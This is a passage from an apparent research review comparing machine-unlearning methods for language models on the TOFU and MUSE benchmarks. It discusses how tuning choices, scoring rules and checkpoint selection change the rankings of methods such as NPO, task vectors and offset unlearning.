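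l(θ_original − α · d) ≈ l(θ_original) − α · (l(θ_original + d) − l(θ_original))

The right-hand side is the Harry Potter formula without its ReLU. Task vectors are just as close to gradient ascent. If the copy takes one ordinary gradient descent step, subtracting that step from the original model is a step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the methods diverge, because the copy's gradients shrink as it memorises the text, while the gradients in gradient ascent don't.

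Lee and colleagues trained the reinforced copy for ten epochs and used it for both subtractions. A method should come as close as possible to the retrained model in every column:

| Model | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: utility | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
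| Gradient ascent or NPO alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Harry Potter method, subtraction only | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

On News, the Harry Potter subtraction matches the retrained model on verbatim text but removes too much knowledge and halves utility. NPO with a KL penalty forgets too little but keeps about four-fifths of the utility. Both fail the privacy test badly, in opposite directions (110 and −96, respectively), so neither is clearly better.

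On Books, the subtraction stops the model from reciting the novels and keeps far more utility than NPO (95% confidence intervals of 56 to 71 and 37 to 53). But its knowledge score of 55.7 is statistically indistinguishable from the original model's, while NPO's is close to the retrained model's. Utility on this task is measured with questions about the Harry Potter wiki, so a method that doesn't remove facts about the books will do well on it.

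In their introduction, Lee and colleagues describe task vectors as especially effective at removing memorisation, but their results contradict this. The task vector barely changed the model, even though they report a strength of α = 512. Ten epochs on News take about 120 training steps, enough for the optimiser to move a weight by about 0.001 at their learning rate of 10^−5. Multiplied by 512, that change could be far larger than a typical weight in such a model, and the output should have been gibberish. An error in applying or reporting the vector seems likely, so these figures are weak evidence about task vectors in general.

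The direct baselines weren't well tuned either. Lee and colleagues used one learning rate for everything and checked utility only at the end of each epoch. On both tasks, gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term had destroyed all of the model's utility by the first check. Their experiments with larger forget sets and repeated requests covered only gradient ascent and NPO, so they don't show whether using a second model would have worked better.

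### How tuning changes the ranking

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU's 10% task, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They gave each method 27 tuning trials, although the grids they list contain between 20 and 27 settings. They chose the best setting by forgetting and utility alone, because their privacy measure needs a retrained model that a developer wouldn't have. The final ranking combined forgetting, utility and privacy. UNDIAL came third, behind RMU and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model.

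Merchant and Levy used the same scoring framework with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They searched eight learning rates and every length from one to ten epochs:

| Method | Combined, Dorna and colleagues | Privacy | Combined, Merchant and Levy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
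| NPO | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

UNDIAL easily beats NPO in Dorna and colleagues' study but loses to it in Merchant and Levy's. The studies used models of different sizes, but the difference in learning rates probably matters more. Merchant and Levy's best NPO run used a learning rate of 4 × 10^−6 for two epochs, and their best gradient-difference run used 2 × 10^−6 for three. Dorna and colleagues tried nothing below 10^−5 for NPO or gradient difference. Lower learning rates evidently make direct fine-tuning much more competitive, which weakens the case for a second model when the baseline it beat had collapsed.

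Merchant and Levy appear to have chosen each setting by the combined score, which includes privacy. NPO's 0.67 is therefore close to the best it can do when a retrained model is available for tuning. A developer without one might get closer to 0.15. Merchant and Levy also used the retrained model to choose α for Divergence Decoding, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but both scores are probably optimistic.

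The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. When Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the final score, gradient difference rose from last place to first with 0.87, and UNDIAL fell to seventh with 0.40. The retrained model, which scored 0.31 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility, would get about 0.47 under that rule. Gradient difference therefore ranks first because it forgets more than the retrained model does, while UNDIAL's score is much closer to the retrained model's.

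Merchant and Levy also reran the Harry Potter method, which scored 0.56. It kept 94% of the original model's utility but scored below even plain gradient ascent (0.63). Two other published methods in their comparison, LUNAR and GUARD, scored 0.02, the same as the untouched model. When a rerun has no effect, the cause may be a problem with the new implementation or its settings, so one bad score reported by the developers of a competing method is weak evidence against a method.

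The format of the training data can also be tuned. Zhong and colleagues trained each baseline in two formats, raw forget text and question-answer pairs, and reported the better result. They also enlarged the MUSE Books test from 100 questions to 500. With 100 questions, a knowledge score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which 500 similar questions should reduce to about three.

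### The conflict over offset unlearning

Huang and colleagues found offset unlearning competitive with direct fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues, however, measured a utility of zero when they tested it on the same TOFU task, forgetting 10 of the 200 authors, with the same kind of loss (gradient ascent plus a KL penalty).

Huang and colleagues didn't report TOFU's combined utility, but it can be calculated as the harmonic mean of the nine scores they give. For this loss, it is 0.51 with the offset and 0.33 with direct fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues measured 0.35 for direct fine-tuning, so the two studies have similar baseline results and differ only in their results for the offset.

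| | Huang and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model to unlearn | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B |
| Offset models | Two of 7B | Two of 7B |
| Parameters trained | Adapters only | Apparently all |
| Epochs | 5 | Up to 10 |
| Learning rate | Adjusted until forgetting matched the retrained model | 10^−5 |
| Checkpoint reported | The run that matched | The epoch with the highest forget quality |
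| ROUGE-L, forgotten authors | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L, retained authors | 46.1 | 0 |
| Utility | 0.51 | 0 |

The main difference is how far the unlearning went. Huang and colleagues stopped at the retrained model's level. In Ji and colleagues' run, the model's output had almost no overlap with the forgotten answers, which suggests that the model no longer produced sensible answers to anything.

Their rule for choosing an epoch may have favoured that outcome. With NPO as the loss, their offset model scored 37.3 on forgotten authors, close to the retrained model's 39.3, and kept a utility of 0.59. But its forget quality was only 5 × 10^−10. The collapsed model's was much higher, at 10^−4, though that also fails the test. If a run passed through a usable state and later collapsed, a rule based only on forget quality could easily select an epoch after the collapse.

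The results for different forget sets also suggest too much training. With a batch size of 32, ten epochs take at most 20 steps on the 1% task, about 70 on the 5% task and about 130 on the 10% task. The offset version had a utility of 0.52 on the 1% task, almost the same as direct fine-tuning (0.53), but only 0 and 0.04 on the two larger tasks. Huang and colleagues' training curves also fit this pattern, because at first the offset version lost knowledge of both forgotten and retained authors faster than direct fine-tuning did.

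The choice of loss matters as well. On the 5% task, the offset version with NPO had higher utility than NPO applied directly (0.59 against 0.48). In Huang and colleagues' own results, the calculated utilities for the four losses are:

| Loss | Direct fine-tuning | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| KL minimisation | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Relabelling | 0.56 | 0.59 |

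The large gains come mostly from the probabilities that the models give to correct answers about retained authors. Direct fine-tuning with gradient ascent and KL minimisation sharply reduced these probabilities.

But overtraining can't easily explain why offset unlearning also did badly in Merchant and Levy's test, because they tuned the learning rate. They steered an 8-billion-parameter model, possibly with much smaller offset models than Huang and colleagues used, which could make it harder for the offset to distinguish between similar authors. Cong and colleagues' rerun produced almost the same pattern as Ji and colleagues', so it may have used similar settings.

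Offset unlearning therefore seems able to match direct fine-tuning if training stops at the right point, but nobody else has reproduced Huang and colleagues' result. A good test would repeat Ji and colleagues' experiment, save the model every few steps, and compare the offset and direct versions at equal levels of forgetting.

### Image classifiers

The independent evidence for the incompetent teacher is mostly unfavourable. Cadet and colleagues tuned the methods evenly and found that plain fine-tuning on the retain set was among the most reliable, unlike the incompetent teacher. Spartalis and colleagues tuned less evenly, and also found the incompetent teacher furthest from retraining in most cases. A random teacher is easy to try, but plain fine-tuning is the simplest direct method and a strong alternative.

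### Results by condition

**Size of the forget set.** ULD's large lead on TOFU's 10% task is limited evidence that a second model helps more as the forget set grows, because Ji and colleagues fixed the number of epochs. A larger forget set therefore also meant more training steps, at a learning rate that was probably too high for the direct methods. In Merchant and Levy's better-tuned comparison on MUSE News, Divergence Decoding tied with most direct methods.

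A second model doesn't reliably protect the retained knowledge that most resembles the forget set. Results for ULD conflict. Cong and colleagues' rerun confirmed that it preserves most of the model's knowledge of retained authors, but in Merchant and Levy's test it reduced utility far more than NPO did. Offset unlearning's results on retained and real authors are also mixed.

**Verbatim text and facts.** On MUSE Books, the Harry Potter subtraction is the better choice if the aim is only to stop recitation, but the worse one if the model should also forget the plot. Divergence Decoding's linear rule is worse at stopping recitation and better at removing knowledge of the plot. The type of auxiliary model therefore matters more than whether one is used.

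A developer who can see a model's logits but not change its weights can't fine-tune it, which leaves steering. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this restriction need not reduce utility much. If outsiders can download the weights, the choice is between direct fine-tuning and distillation, and neither large benchmark shows which is better. Dorna and colleagues included tests of relearning and weight compression in their framework, but they used them to judge the evaluation metrics and didn't rank the eight methods by how well their forgetting lasted.

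The strongest results for auxiliary models, from contrastive decoding and Divergence Decoding, were reported by the methods' own developers. MUSE and OpenUnlearning include neither method. On TOFU, Divergence Decoding is also given a ready-made clean small model, while gradient ascent is given only the original model and the text to forget. A fair test would count the compute needed to make the clean model, or let the direct method learn from the same model. It would also test unlearning of material from pretraining.
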